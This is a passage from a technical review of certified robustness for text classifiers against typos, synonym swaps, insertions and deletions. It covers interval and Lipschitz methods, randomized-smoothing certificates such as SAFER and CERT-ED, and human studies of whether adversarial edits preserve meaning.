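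Jones and colleagues compare their result with a robust accuracy of 74.9 per cent for the SST classifier of Huang and colleagues. That figure matches the accuracy of the adversarially trained network under the HotFlip attack. The network trained for verification scored 73.1 per cent under exhaustive testing, so the codes did better than the comparison suggests, and they did so against a much larger set of typos.

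Accuracy can fall much less when the typos follow a simpler pattern. If an attacker can only rearrange a word's inner letters, the word's code can be its first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order and its last letter, so "film" and "flim" share a code. With these codes, BERT scored 93.2 per cent on SST-2 with or without the typos, while ordinary BERT scored 93.8 per cent on unaltered text.

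### Following the edits through a recurrent network

Robust Encodings works on one word at a time, so it does not cover a missing or repeated word. Zhang and colleagues described edits more generally, as small programs. Each program specifies which pieces of text it applies to, what may replace them and how many times it may run. One program deletes a common word, turning "They are at school" into "They at school" or "They are school". Another swaps adjacent vowels, turning "house" into "huose". Programs can run together if their edits don't overlap.

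Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni's first training method, from 2020, used intervals only for edits that preserve the text's length. It searched for harmful examples of other edits, so it gave no proof for insertions or deletions. Their 2021 paper, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, introduced ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), which gives proofs for both.

An LSTM has the same memory, or state, after processing the same opening words, so ARC computes that state only once for all altered texts that share those words. ARC also counts the words of the original and altered texts separately, so the two texts can differ in length. Deleting a word advances only the original text's count.

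Write H_S(i, j) for the set of states that the network can reach after i words of an altered text, when those words come from the first j words of the original and the attacker has used exactly the edits in S. Suppose that edit k replaces s_k words with t_k words. Then H_S(i, j) contains

- LSTM(x_j, h) for every state h in H_S(i − 1, j − 1), which covers texts whose latest word is unchanged
- LSTM(z, h) for every edit k in S that applies to the latest s_k words, every permitted replacement z and every state h in H_S₋ₖ(i − t_k, j − s_k), where S−k means S with one use of edit k removed

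The calculation starts from the network's initial state, with no words processed and no edits used.

In the paper's main example, the text is "to the movie". The attacker may delete either "to" or "the", and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". Deleting one word from "to the" leaves either "the" or "to", so H(1, 2) contains two states. The whole text has nine versions, and processing each separately would take 21 LSTM steps.

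For long texts, the sets grow too large even when states are shared. ARC therefore replaces each set with an interval for every number in the state, and merges intervals when two sets of edits lead to the same place. Processing "To the movie" then takes seven steps instead of 21. Merging is sound, but the merged interval can include many values that neither set contains. For example, if one set of values lies between 1 and 2 and another between 10 and 12, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12.

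For a fixed set of edits, the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the text and also grows with the product of the limits on how often each edit may be applied, so the method suits small limits. ARC keeps separate intervals for texts with no edits and texts with one, so with a limit of one edit it does not allow every position to change at once, whereas the plain box does.

Zhang and colleagues report that networks trained with ARC withstood combinations of edits better than networks trained with earlier methods, and that ARC certified a high share of texts for the ARC-trained networks. The programs can work on characters as well as words, so they can also describe spelling errors. ARC covers LSTMs and related networks, including those that process a text in both directions, but not BERT, in which each token's vector depends on the words on both sides.

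### Limiting the effect of each edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues take a simpler approach with LipsLev, a method for convolutional networks that process characters. If no single edit can lower the margin by more than G, then k edits cannot lower it by more than kG. Mathematicians call G a Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down:

certified radius = ⌊margin / G⌋

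With more than two labels, the calculation compares the correct label with each of the others and keeps the smallest result. If the division is exact, the last edit might produce a tie. One run of the classifier gives the margin, and there is no need to list the altered texts.

Finding G requires measuring how far an edit moves the numbers inside the network. The Levenshtein distance applies only to symbols, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues use an extension of it called the ERP distance. The ERP distance between two sequences of vectors is the smallest total for turning one into the other by replacing, inserting and deleting vectors. Each replacement adds the distance between the two vectors to the total, and each insertion or deletion adds the vector's length.

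Each layer then has a constant that is meant to limit how much it can increase this distance:

- **Embeddings.** M(E) is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. This is the most that one edit can change the sequence of embeddings.
- **Convolution.** The layer slides a window of q characters along the text and multiplies the vectors in it by q sets of weights, K₁ to K_q. Its constant is M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, because each character appears once in every place in the window.
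- **Final scores.** The network applies ReLU, which does not increase distances, and adds up the results over the text. The last constant is ‖w_y − w_c‖, where w_y and w_c are the weights for the correct label and a competing one.

G is the product of these constants, with one convolution constant for each convolutional layer.

For a small invented example, give each character one number between −0.5 and 0.5, with both extremes in use. The longest vector has length 0.5 and the largest distance is 1.0, so M(E) = 1.0. If the window covers two characters with weights 0.6 and −0.2, then M(K) = 0.8. Let the final weight be 1.0 for positive and −0.5 for negative, a difference of 1.5. Then

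G = 1.5 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.2

A positive review with a margin of 3.0 has a certified radius of ⌊3.0 / 1.2⌋ = 2. Two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6, but three might make it negative.

#### An error in the proof

The published constant is valid for replacements, but it can be too small for insertions and deletions when the window is wide. For example, suppose the alphabet has two letters, a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and the window spans ten characters with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. Then M(E) is 1 and M(K) is 10. If the final weights differ by 1, the theorem implies that one edit changes the margin by at most 10.

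In the long text "ababab…", the windows alternate between 5 and −5, and ReLU changes each −5 to zero. Deleting one "b" with at least nine letters on either side removes ten windows, five of which gave 5, for a total of 25. Nine new windows span the gap and give −4, 3, −2, 1, 0, −1, 2, −3 and 4, which add up to 10 after ReLU. The other windows do not change, so one deletion moves the margin by 15.

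The mistake is in the convolution step, where the proof aligns the original and altered texts separately for each weight in the window. It should use the same alignment for all the weights. The limit does hold in the earlier example with a window of two. Using a larger constant would repair the guarantee but reduce the number of texts that can be certified. With the published constant, a LipsLev certificate proves robustness only to character replacements.

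The example is artificial, and trained networks may never behave this way. The experiments use windows of five characters for SST-2 and ten for the other collections.

#### Training and results

A normally trained network is too sensitive for the method. In one test on SST-2, such a network classified 89.0 per cent of unaltered sentences correctly, but its G was about 2,850 and LipsLev could not certify any of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This reduced accuracy to 62.8 per cent.

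They also tried adding a penalty for a large G to the training loss. With a strong penalty, accuracy on unaltered sentences was 56.2 per cent and certified accuracy was 55.7 per cent, the same score as always choosing the more common label. The network's output had become almost constant, so edits to the text could hardly change it.

The table gives the main results as percentages, averaged over three training runs. The figures for Fake-News, a collection of news articles, come from only 50 of them. The researchers trained networks with several ways of measuring vector length, and each row shows the one with the highest LipsLev score at one edit.

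| Texts | Unaltered | Every version, 1 edit | Interval bounds, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

LipsLev's advantage is speed. It checked an IMDB review in about 0.005 seconds, compared with 130 seconds for exhaustive testing and 138 for interval bounds. At these rates, checking 1,000 reviews would take five seconds with LipsLev and about 36 hours with exhaustive testing.

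For a single edit, however, exhaustive testing is feasible and finds more than twice as many robust IMDB reviews as LipsLev. Its proof is also valid for insertions and deletions. LipsLev is more useful at two or more edits, where exhaustive testing ran out of time, but it certified only 5.90 per cent of IMDB reviews. The attack left 59.77 per cent correctly classified, so the true share of robust reviews could be anywhere between these two figures.

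The LipsLev scores at one edit never exceed the exhaustive ones, so these averages are no evidence of false certificates. The same check can't be made at two edits because there are no exhaustive results.

In tests on AG News and SST-2 with one to four convolutional layers, both clean and certified accuracy fell as the network became deeper.

#### Why longer texts were easier

The texts that LipsLev certified at one edit were longer on average than the rest, with 259 characters versus 228 on AG News and 127 versus 98 on SST-2. Exhaustive testing showed the same pattern, so loose bounds alone do not explain it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that changing one character usually alters the meaning of a long text less than that of a short one.

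The network also adds up evidence from every position, so a long review with many favourable phrases can build up a large margin, while the limit on the effect of one edit stays the same. But length is not the only factor, since LipsLev certified a smaller share of IMDB reviews than of AG News items, which are much shorter.

### Tokenizers and transformers

LipsLev gives each character its own embedding, but most current classifiers use word pieces. Misspelling "nature" as "natuee" turns one token into three. This takes one replacement and two insertions, so even a certificate for two token edits would not cover it.

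A proof would need a limit, t, on how many token edits one character edit can cause. A certificate for R token edits would then cover ⌊R / t⌋ character edits. BERT's tokenizer first splits a text at spaces, so a typo inside a word cannot affect the pieces of other words, but a long word can break into many pieces. A mistyped space can join two words or divide one.

Removing the tokenizer causes a different problem. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that transformers that process single characters have done poorly on IMDB reviews. Attention is another obstacle, because a small change can affect its output more when the vectors it multiplies are larger, so no single constant G covers every possible input. Researchers working on images have modified transformers to give them such a constant, or computed one that holds only near a particular input, but neither approach extends easily to texts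 of varying length.

Recent surveys still treat LipsLev as the main example of its kind. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents it in a section on language models, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls it a first step. No published successor appears to give deterministic certificates for the full Levenshtein distance on transformers. Newer work on edit distance, such as *AdaptDel* (2025) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), offers statistical certificates instead.

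### Correcting the spelling first

A company might prefer to correct the typos and leave its classifier unchanged. Jones and colleagues tested this with a corrector by Pruthi and others (2019), a recurrent network trained on randomly misspelled text. On SST-2, BERT with the corrector classified 89.6 per cent of unaltered reviews correctly and 53.2 per cent under attack, compared with 8.7 per cent under attack for BERT alone. The corrector was still much less reliable than the codes, and the search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible typos, so a more thorough attack could lower its accuracy further. Pruthi and others reported 75.0 per cent when the attacker could make only one typo per review, which is still less than the codes achieved with a typo in every word.

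Encoding a word is easier than correcting it, because the code only has to be the same for the word and its typos, whereas a corrector must recover the right word. If a corrector turns one typo of "dull" into "dull" and another into "full", the classifier receives two different reviews.

To cover this failure, one must not just certify the classifier but find every text that the corrector can produce from an allowed misspelling, then prove that the classifier labels them all correctly. If the corrector always restores the original text, it is enough to run the classifier once on that text.

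The first step would be easy with a corrector that treats each word separately. For "the movie was miserable", we would run the corrector on the 728 misspelled and correct forms and list the outputs for each word. These lists are substitution sets, so the second step could use the interval methods for word replacement, or exhaustive testing if the lists are short. A corrector that turns typos of "miserable" into different words would fail this check only if one of those words changed the label.

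Good correctors use context, so a proof can no longer treat each word separately. The correction of "miserable" may depend on how the writer misspelled "movie", so in principle the proof has to consider all 431,842,320 versions. Jones and colleagues call such a search intractable. They consider it necessary because existing correctors are far from perfect, and a wrongly corrected word can make the classifier err. A method like ARC might be able to bound the scores that a recurrent corrector gives to each candidate word. Wherever either of two candidates could score highest, the proof would have to include both in the substitution set. A corrector that is often uncertain would produce large sets, and the classifier would have to withstand every combination of words from them.

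## Statistical certificates from randomly altered copies

Deterministic proofs depend on a network's internal arithmetic, which limits them to small models. Randomised smoothing only requires running the classifier, so it works with a model of any size. It classifies thousands of randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. The size of the majority determines how many edits that result is guaranteed to withstand.

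### The vote defines a new classifier

Let f be an existing classifier, and let a random copy of a text x be the result of altering x at random, for example by deleting each word with probability 0.9. For each label c, let p_c(x) be the probability that f gives label c to a random copy of x. The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the highest p_c(x).

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, which can behave very differently from the original classifier f. When Ye and colleagues attacked ordinary BERT with TextFooler, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 91 to 20.1 per cent. The smoothed classifier they built from BERT has a certified accuracy of 87.35 per cent against synonym substitution. A company that wants this protection has to run the whole vote on every review.

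A review of n words has 2ⁿ possible deletion patterns, so researchers estimate p_c(x) from a sample. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 new ones to measure its share of the vote. New copies are needed because the label that wins in one sample may lead partly by chance. If the most common label differs between the two samples, the text gets a certified radius of zero.

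Suppose the classifier labels 3,825 of the 4,000 copies, or 95.6 per cent, positive. The true share could be slightly lower. The usual method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, finds the lowest true share that would still give a count at least this high 5 per cent of the time. Here that share is just above 0.95, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is at least 0.95.

For each review, this leaves up to a 5 per cent chance that the sample has overstated the share. Across 1,000 reviews, up to 50 bounds could be wrong on average. A wrong bound does not always produce a false certificate, because the rest of the calculation assumes the worst possible f.

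### Random synonyms

A certificate also needs a limit on how much an attacker's edits can change the vote, which comes from the overlap between the random copies of the original text and those of the edited text. If the two distributions of copies overlap by 90 per cent, the outputs of f on the shared part are the same for both texts, so the two vote shares can differ by at most 0.1.

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, replaces every word with one drawn at random from a pool of similar words, each equally likely. Suppose an attacker replaces the word w with its synonym w′. A copy of the original draws a word that is in both pools with probability

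|P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|

where P(w) is the pool for w, and the two pools have the same size. Let q be the smallest such overlap for any permitted synonym of w. The draws at different positions are independent, so all the changed positions receive shared words with probability at least q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R, where R is the number of words the attacker may replace and the q values are the R smallest in the text. In that case the copies of both texts follow the same distribution. No vote share can therefore change by more than

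D = 1 − q₁q₂…q_R

The correct label's share could fall by D while the next-highest label's share rises by D, so the lead must be greater than 2D. With two labels, the correct label's share must therefore be above 0.5 + D.

Suppose each word's pool has 100 words, the pools for "funny" and "amusing" share 90, and the pools for "film" and "movie" share 95. For "very funny film", D is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. If the classifier labels 80 per cent of the copies positive, it will still label at least 65.5 per cent positive after both swaps, so the review gets a certificate.

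When every word in a long review may change, the product of the overlaps can be too small to certify the prediction. With 100 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.95 for each, it is 0.006. SAFER works on IMDB partly because it fills its pools by following chains of synonyms, up to a limit of 100 words. If the chains reach fewer than 100 words, the pool contains all of them, and every word in that group has the same pool. The random copies are then drawn the same way whichever of these words the writer used. Swapping one for another therefore doesn't affect the vote, and only words in larger groups reduce the product.

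The pool size controls a trade-off, which the researchers measured on IMDB with a convolutional network.

| Largest pool | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger pools overlap more, so the gap between the two columns shrinks. Larger pools also contain words less similar in meaning to the original, which makes the copies harder to classify.

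With a convolutional network and the same synonyms, the interval method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.7 per cent of IMDB reviews. SAFER's 81.2 per cent is only slightly better, and its certificates are statistical. SAFER's main advantage is that it also works with BERT. Neither method did well on Amazon reviews, where SAFER certified 24.9 per cent and the interval method 14.0 per cent.

Ye and colleagues also prove that D is the tightest limit the vote shares alone can give, because some classifier with the same shares would lose the full D. A tighter certificate therefore needs more information about f.

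### Random deletion

Certificates based on random deletion cover typos, added words and missing words, which a SAFER certificate does not. Huang and others introduced random deletion as RS-Del in 2023 to protect a malware detector with two possible outputs. CERT-ED extends it to text and to any number of labels.

Let *p* be the probability of deleting each word and *v* the correct label's share of the vote on the original text. Suppose the attacker inserts *a* words, deletes *b* and replaces *s*. The remaining original words appear in both texts in the same order.

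- A random copy of the original loses all of the b + s words that the attacker deleted or replaced with probability p^(b+s). What is left is a sequence that the altered text can also produce.
- All other copies together have probability 1 − p^(b+s). Even if every one of them voted for the correct label, the shared copies must supply at least v − 1 + p^(b+s) of its votes.
- To produce a shared copy, the altered text has to lose its a + s new words instead of b + s old ones. This multiplies the copy's probability by p^(a−b).

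The correct label's share on the altered text, v′, therefore satisfies

v′ ≥ p^(a−b) × (v − 1 + p^(b+s))

If the attacker only replaces words, this becomes v′ ≥ v − 1 + pˢ. For the review above, with v at least 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.9, the lower limits are:

| Number of edits | All replacements | All insertions | All deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 − 1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.540 | 0.561 | 0.915 |
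| 6 | 0.95 − 1 + 0.9⁶ = 0.481 | 0.505 | 0.906 |

With two labels, the correct one wins if its share of the vote is above 0.5. Five replacements cannot change the winner, and no other mix of five edits gives a smaller lower limit on the correct label's share, so the certified radius is five edits. With six edits, the lower limit falls below 0.5, so the result is "unknown".

With more than two labels, a rival can gain votes while the correct label loses them. If μ is the lower bound on the winner's share and μ′ the upper bound on the runner-up's, the radius is

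⌊log_p (1 − (μ − μ′)/2)⌋

For μ = 0.95 and μ′ = 0.05, this again gives five.

These edits are to whole words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues split the text at spaces and delete words before the model's own tokenizer processes it. "Fumny" so counts as one replaced word, however many pieces the tokenizer splits it into, and a radius of five covers any misspellings in up to five words. This avoids the problem tokenizers cause for deterministic proofs about spelling. A missing space counts as two edits, since turning "funny film" into "funnyfilm" takes one deletion and one replacement. The same method could certify character edits by deleting characters instead, but the published experiments use words.

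### What a deletion rate of 0.9 leaves

Copies of a 20-word review keep two words on average. About 12 per cent of the copies are empty, 27 per cent have one word, 29 per cent have two and 32 per cent have more.

The classifier must give every empty copy the same label. If that label is negative, a positive 20-word review can get at most 88 per cent of the vote, which certifies at most four edits. So for at least one of the two labels, no 20-word review can reach 95 per cent.

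The actual limit is often much lower, as this invented 20-word review shows: "We watched this at home last night and my kids thought it was a funny film from start to finish." Nine in ten copies lose the word "funny", and these are indistinguishable from the copies that lose "dull" when the review has that word instead. If the smoothed classifier labels both versions correctly, fewer than half of the "dull" version's copies get a positive vote, so at most 56 per cent of the copies without the key word can get one. Even if every copy containing "funny" gets a positive vote, the total is at most 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1, or about 0.6. That is too low to certify a single edit, which is the right result because replacing one word reverses the opinion.

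Longer reviews retain more words after deletion, and the IMDB reviews in the CERT-ED experiments average 231 words. The table shows how the deletion rate affected a smoothed version of RoBERTa. RoBERTa's accuracy without smoothing was 93.5 per cent. The third column gives the radius that a unanimous vote would certify, calculated from the formula.

| Deletion rate | Words left on average | Highest possible radius | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Median certified radius |
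|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 | 0 | 94.3% | 0 |
| 80% | 46 | 3 | 89.6% | 1 |
| 90% | 23 | 6 | 88.3% | 2 |
| 95% | 12 | 13 | 85.6% | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 68 | 68.0% | 6 |

A rate of 50 per cent does not reduce accuracy, but nothing can be certified at that rate because replacing one word could change half the votes. At 99 per cent, the vote is still correct on 68 per cent of reviews, although the average copy has only two words.

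Sentiment classifiers are hard to certify with this method. The emails in the SpamAssassin collection have almost the same average length (228 words), but their median radius at a deletion rate of 90 per cent was six, the highest possible. Huang, Marchant and colleagues suggest that the sentiment of a review can depend on a single adjective, while the evidence for tasks such as detecting fake news is spread across the text.

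### Other ways to alter the copies

RanMASK, which Zeng and others published in 2023, replaces random words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them. If it masks each word independently with probability p, it hides all s substituted words with probability pˢ, which gives the same limit as deletion. But masking preserves the length of the text, so a copy of a 20-word review can never match a copy of a 21-word one, and the certificate doesn't cover even a single inserted word.

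Deletion was also slightly more accurate on IMDB. At a rate of 90 per cent, CERT-ED labelled 88.3 per cent of unaltered reviews correctly and RanMASK 86.9 per cent. At 95 per cent, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Both had a median radius of two at the 90 per cent rate, but CERT-ED's median certificate covered at least three times as many texts because it includes insertions and deletions.

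The comparison was less clear when Huang, Marchant and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews with no limit on the number of edits. TextFooler reduced ordinary RoBERTa to 8 per cent accuracy, RanMASK to 53 per cent and CERT-ED to 54 per cent. BAE-I, an attack that inserts words, left RanMASK with 81.9 per cent and CERT-ED with 71.1 per cent, although only CERT-ED has a guarantee against insertions. This is probably because each attack had a ten-minute limit. RanMASK takes longer to run, so most BAE-I attacks on it ran out of time, and the researchers counted those as failures.

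#### Noise in embedding space

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, treat word edits as changes to vectors and to word order. They use a different kind of randomness for each operation:

- **Synonym substitution.** Random replacements favour the closest synonyms, unlike SAFER's equal chances.
- **Reordering.** The method shuffles word positions at random.
- **Insertion.** It adds bell-curve noise to the word vectors.
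- **Deletion.** It sets randomly chosen word vectors to zero.

The reported average certified accuracy is 81.7 per cent for LSTM and BERT classifiers tested on AG News, Amazon and IMDB. That figure can't be compared directly with a number of word edits. The insertion and deletion certificates have one radius for movement of the vectors and another for reordering. The text is padded at the end to a fixed length, and inserting a word near the start moves every later word, so even one insertion can require a large reordering radius.

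Huang, Marchant and colleagues, who developed a competing method, found that for texts of more than two tokens, these two radii guarantee robustness to zero edits if the attacker may insert or delete a word anywhere. This is consistent with the Text-CRS certificates, which cover some insertions and deletions but not every possible single one.

#### A deletion rate that depends on length

A long review can lose a larger share of its words and still be clear. *AdaptDel*, by the same group as CERT-ED, therefore sets the deletion rate for a review of n words at

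max(p₀, 1 − k/n)

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k is roughly the number of words to keep. With p₀ = 0.9 and k = 23 for IMDB, a 92-word review has a rate of 0.9 and a 460-word review has a rate of 0.95. The highest possible radius for the longer review rises from about 6 to about 13.

The proof becomes harder because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. The altered text then produces some shared copies much less often than others, depending on how many words those copies keep. To be safe, the calculation assumes the correct votes fall on the copies that become rarest. It then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements at each radius.

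AdaptDel+, a variant, groups reviews by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table compares the methods on IMDB. The radii are averages over reviews, counting misclassified ones as zero. The masking and deletion methods all use RoBERTa.

| Method | Edits covered | Unit | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER, convolutional network | listed synonyms, in every position at once | word | 88.1% | 81.2% of reviews |
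| SAFER, BERT | the same | word | not given | 87.4% of reviews |
| RanMASK, 90% | replacement by any word | word | 86.9% | radius 2.33 |
| CERT-ED, 90% | any replacement, insertion or deletion | word | 88.3% | radius 2.35 |
| AdaptDel, 90% minimum | the same | word | 88.0% | radius 2.86 |
| AdaptDel+ | the same | word | 88.1% | radius 2.77 |

A SAFER certificate can cover a review in which every word has been replaced by a listed synonym, but it doesn't cover even one misspelling that is missing from the list. A CERT-ED certificate with a radius of two covers any two misspellings, but not three synonym substitutions.

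*AdaptDel* reports improvements of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts covered, but not on sentiment data. On IMDB, the median number covered by AdaptDel was only about twice that for CERT-ED, while AdaptDel+ covered fewer. Results were weaker on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings. Accuracy fell from 69.3 per cent without smoothing to 57.0 per cent with AdaptDel, and the average radius was 0.99. For at least half of the Yelp reviews, the classifier was either wrong or had no certificate for even one edit.

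### Large language models as classifiers

CERT-ED and AdaptDel train RoBERTa on reviews with most of the words missing, so it learns to classify fragments. People who use a large language model through a commercial service may not be able to retrain it, and a fragment such as "home to" gives the model little basis for a decision. *CluCERT* (2025) therefore fills in the gaps to make the text more natural, then uses clustering to filter out copies whose meaning seems to have changed, though both steps can affect the proof.

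The masking proof requires each filled-in copy to depend only on the words that remain visible. A program that guesses the missing word in "very ___ film" meets this requirement, because its guess does not depend on whether the hidden word was "funny" or an attacker's "odd". Replacing the hidden word with one of its synonyms breaks the requirement, because "funny" might become "amusing" while "odd" becomes "strange", and the copies of the two texts would then differ even where the mask hid the attacker's change. A proof for synonym sampling has to measure the overlap between synonym pools instead, as SAFER does, and it gives no protection against a replacement whose pool shares no words with the original's.

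Clustering can make a vote look more decisive than it was. If 60 of 100 copies vote positive and 40 negative, and the filter removes 30 of the negative ones, the positive share rises from 60 to 86 per cent. Ignoring sampling error, the formula for a masking rate of 0.9 would then certify four replacements instead of none. But that formula applies only to the full set of random copies. The filter would make a separate selection from the copies of the attacker's text, and might remove positive ones.

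If the filter judges each copy separately, the proof can count a removed copy in the total as an abstention. The shares are then 60 per cent positive, 10 per cent negative and 30 per cent abstaining, which certifies two replacements. But clustering usually compares the copies with one another, so whether one copy counts can depend on the rest of the sample. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes independent votes, so it does not apply here without a further argument. A certificate from *CluCERT* is therefore reliable only if its proof handles these two steps correctly.

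### The cost in model calls

CERT-ED and AdaptDel make 5,000 model calls for each certified text, whether the certificate covers a thousand altered versions or 10¹⁴. On one A100 graphics processor, certifying an IMDB review took 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 with CERT-ED, 2.9 with AdaptDel and 1.8 with AdaptDel+. Deletion is faster than masking because it gives the model shorter texts. At these speeds, certifying 1,000 reviews takes about 55 minutes with CERT-ED and 3.7 hours with RanMASK.

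Calls to a large language model take much longer. At the speed of Formento and colleagues' attack on Llama, 5,000 calls for each AG News text would take nearly four months, so smoothing would save little time over exhaustively testing up to three synonyms.

If the classifier gives 100 out of 100 copies the same label, the lower bound on that label's share is 0.970, which is enough to certify six edits at a deletion rate of 0.9. The larger sample matters mainly when the labels are divided.

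The certificate describes the majority among all possible copies, so using too few copies to choose the label can undermine the guarantee. In the example with a share of 0.95, five edits could leave the correct label with 54 per cent of the vote. That label would still win a complete count, but a sample of 100 copies would give the wrong majority nearly one time in five. With 1,000 copies, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. The attack experiments on CERT-ED used 100 copies to save time, so some attacks may have succeeded because of sampling error, without changing the true majority.

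### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces most of these calls with a quick test, which makes one randomly altered copy of the text and accepts the label if the model's score for it on that copy is above a threshold. The test sometimes accepts a label that an attacker has changed, so the method sets the threshold to keep the average rate of these errors below a limit, such as 5 per cent.

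Choosing the threshold requires a few hundred typical texts, which do not need labels. The researchers run the full certificate on each. If a text has a certificate, permitted edits cannot change its label, so only the uncertified texts can lead to a false approval. With n texts, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

(1 + number of uncertified texts approved) / (n + 1) ≤ corrected limit

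The corrected limit is stricter than 5 per cent because an attacker's edits can also make the random copy more likely to pass. If the limit were 3 per cent, the quick test could approve at most 11 uncertified texts out of 399.

In an experiment on images, this reduced the number of calls needed for certification from 1,950 to one. Choosing the label still took 50 calls, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. The share of images certified fell from 70 to 56 per cent. Running the full certificate whenever the quick test did not certify an image raised the share to 72 per cent, with an average of 829 calls.

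The text experiment used AG News topics, with CERT-ED as the full certificate and an attacker who could only insert words.

| Words inserted | Full certificate | Approved by the quick test | Measured false-approval risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

The risk stays below 5 per cent in every row, but it is a share of all texts, not just the approved ones. With five insertions, the test approved only 4.5 per cent of texts. If the 3.3 per cent risk was measured on the same texts, nearly three quarters of those approvals lacked support from the full certificate. With one insertion, the same calculation gives about 6 per cent.

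The guarantee also holds only on average over texts and possible calibration sets, so the error rate can be higher for a particular topic or kind of writer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* suggests using the method for tasks where a bounded error rate is acceptable, such as auditing a large dataset or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

The method assumes that the unaltered texts come from the same source as the calibration texts, and that the attacker controls only the edits. This might be reasonable if the attacker tampers with other people's reviews, but someone who writes fake reviews chooses the whole text and can keep submitting the kind on which the quick test does worst.

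## Whether the allowed changes keep the meaning

The perturbation set is an input to the verifier, so a certificate cannot show whether the altered texts still deserve the original label. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked people to read these texts.

### Readers' judgements of altered reviews

The earliest of these studies, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), used a genetic search to change the labels that an LSTM gave to IMDB reviews, replacing at most 20 per cent of the words. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews, and 92.3 per cent of their answers matched the original label, which suggests that the changes mostly kept the reviews' sentiment. In one published example, "terrible" acting became "horrific" and "kids" became "youngsters". The LSTM's label switched from negative to positive, although the review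 was still clearly negative.

The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with their originals. Their average rating was 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, though the rating is near the midpoint of 2.5.

Jia and colleagues adapted their substitution rule from the attack and cite this study as evidence that the rule keeps the label. The study supports their certificates only in part, because the volunteers read reviews with up to a fifth of the words replaced, while the certificates cover texts in which every word with a substitute has changed. Even one substitution can weaken praise, as when "better" replaces "best" in one of Jia and colleagues' examples.

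In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed paid online workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. Ten workers rated each pair from 1 to 5 according to how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The average was 2.70 for the attack by Alzantot and colleagues and 3.28 for TextFooler, both below the 4 ("agree") that the paper proposed as the minimum for an acceptable change.

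Some of TextFooler's replacements explain the low scores. In one film review, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and in another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". BERT changed its label both times, and both changes counted as successful attacks, although the new labels were arguably correct.

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to levels at which judges, on average, agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0 to 13.9 per cent on IMDB and from 93.2 to 5.3 per cent on Yelp. Some of the attacks that still succeeded exposed real errors by BERT. For example, it labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but switched to positive when "films" replaced "film".

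The lower rates may overstate BERT's robustness, because strict thresholds also exclude some good substitutes. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, although they agree that most attacks do not preserve meaning. They had five workers rate each of 400 single replacements, shown with a few surrounding words, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree". TextFooler had the highest average of the four attacks they tested, at 3.47, but only 24 per cent of its replacements scored above 5.

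An attack usually replaces several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all the replacements in a text are acceptable. If each is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, a text with i replacements passes with probability

pⁱ

If the probability p that a single replacement keeps the meaning is 0.24, a text with two replacements has about a 6 per cent chance of keeping its meaning, and a text with three has about a 1.4 per cent chance. They averaged over the number of words each attack replaced and concluded that 96 to 99 per cent of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

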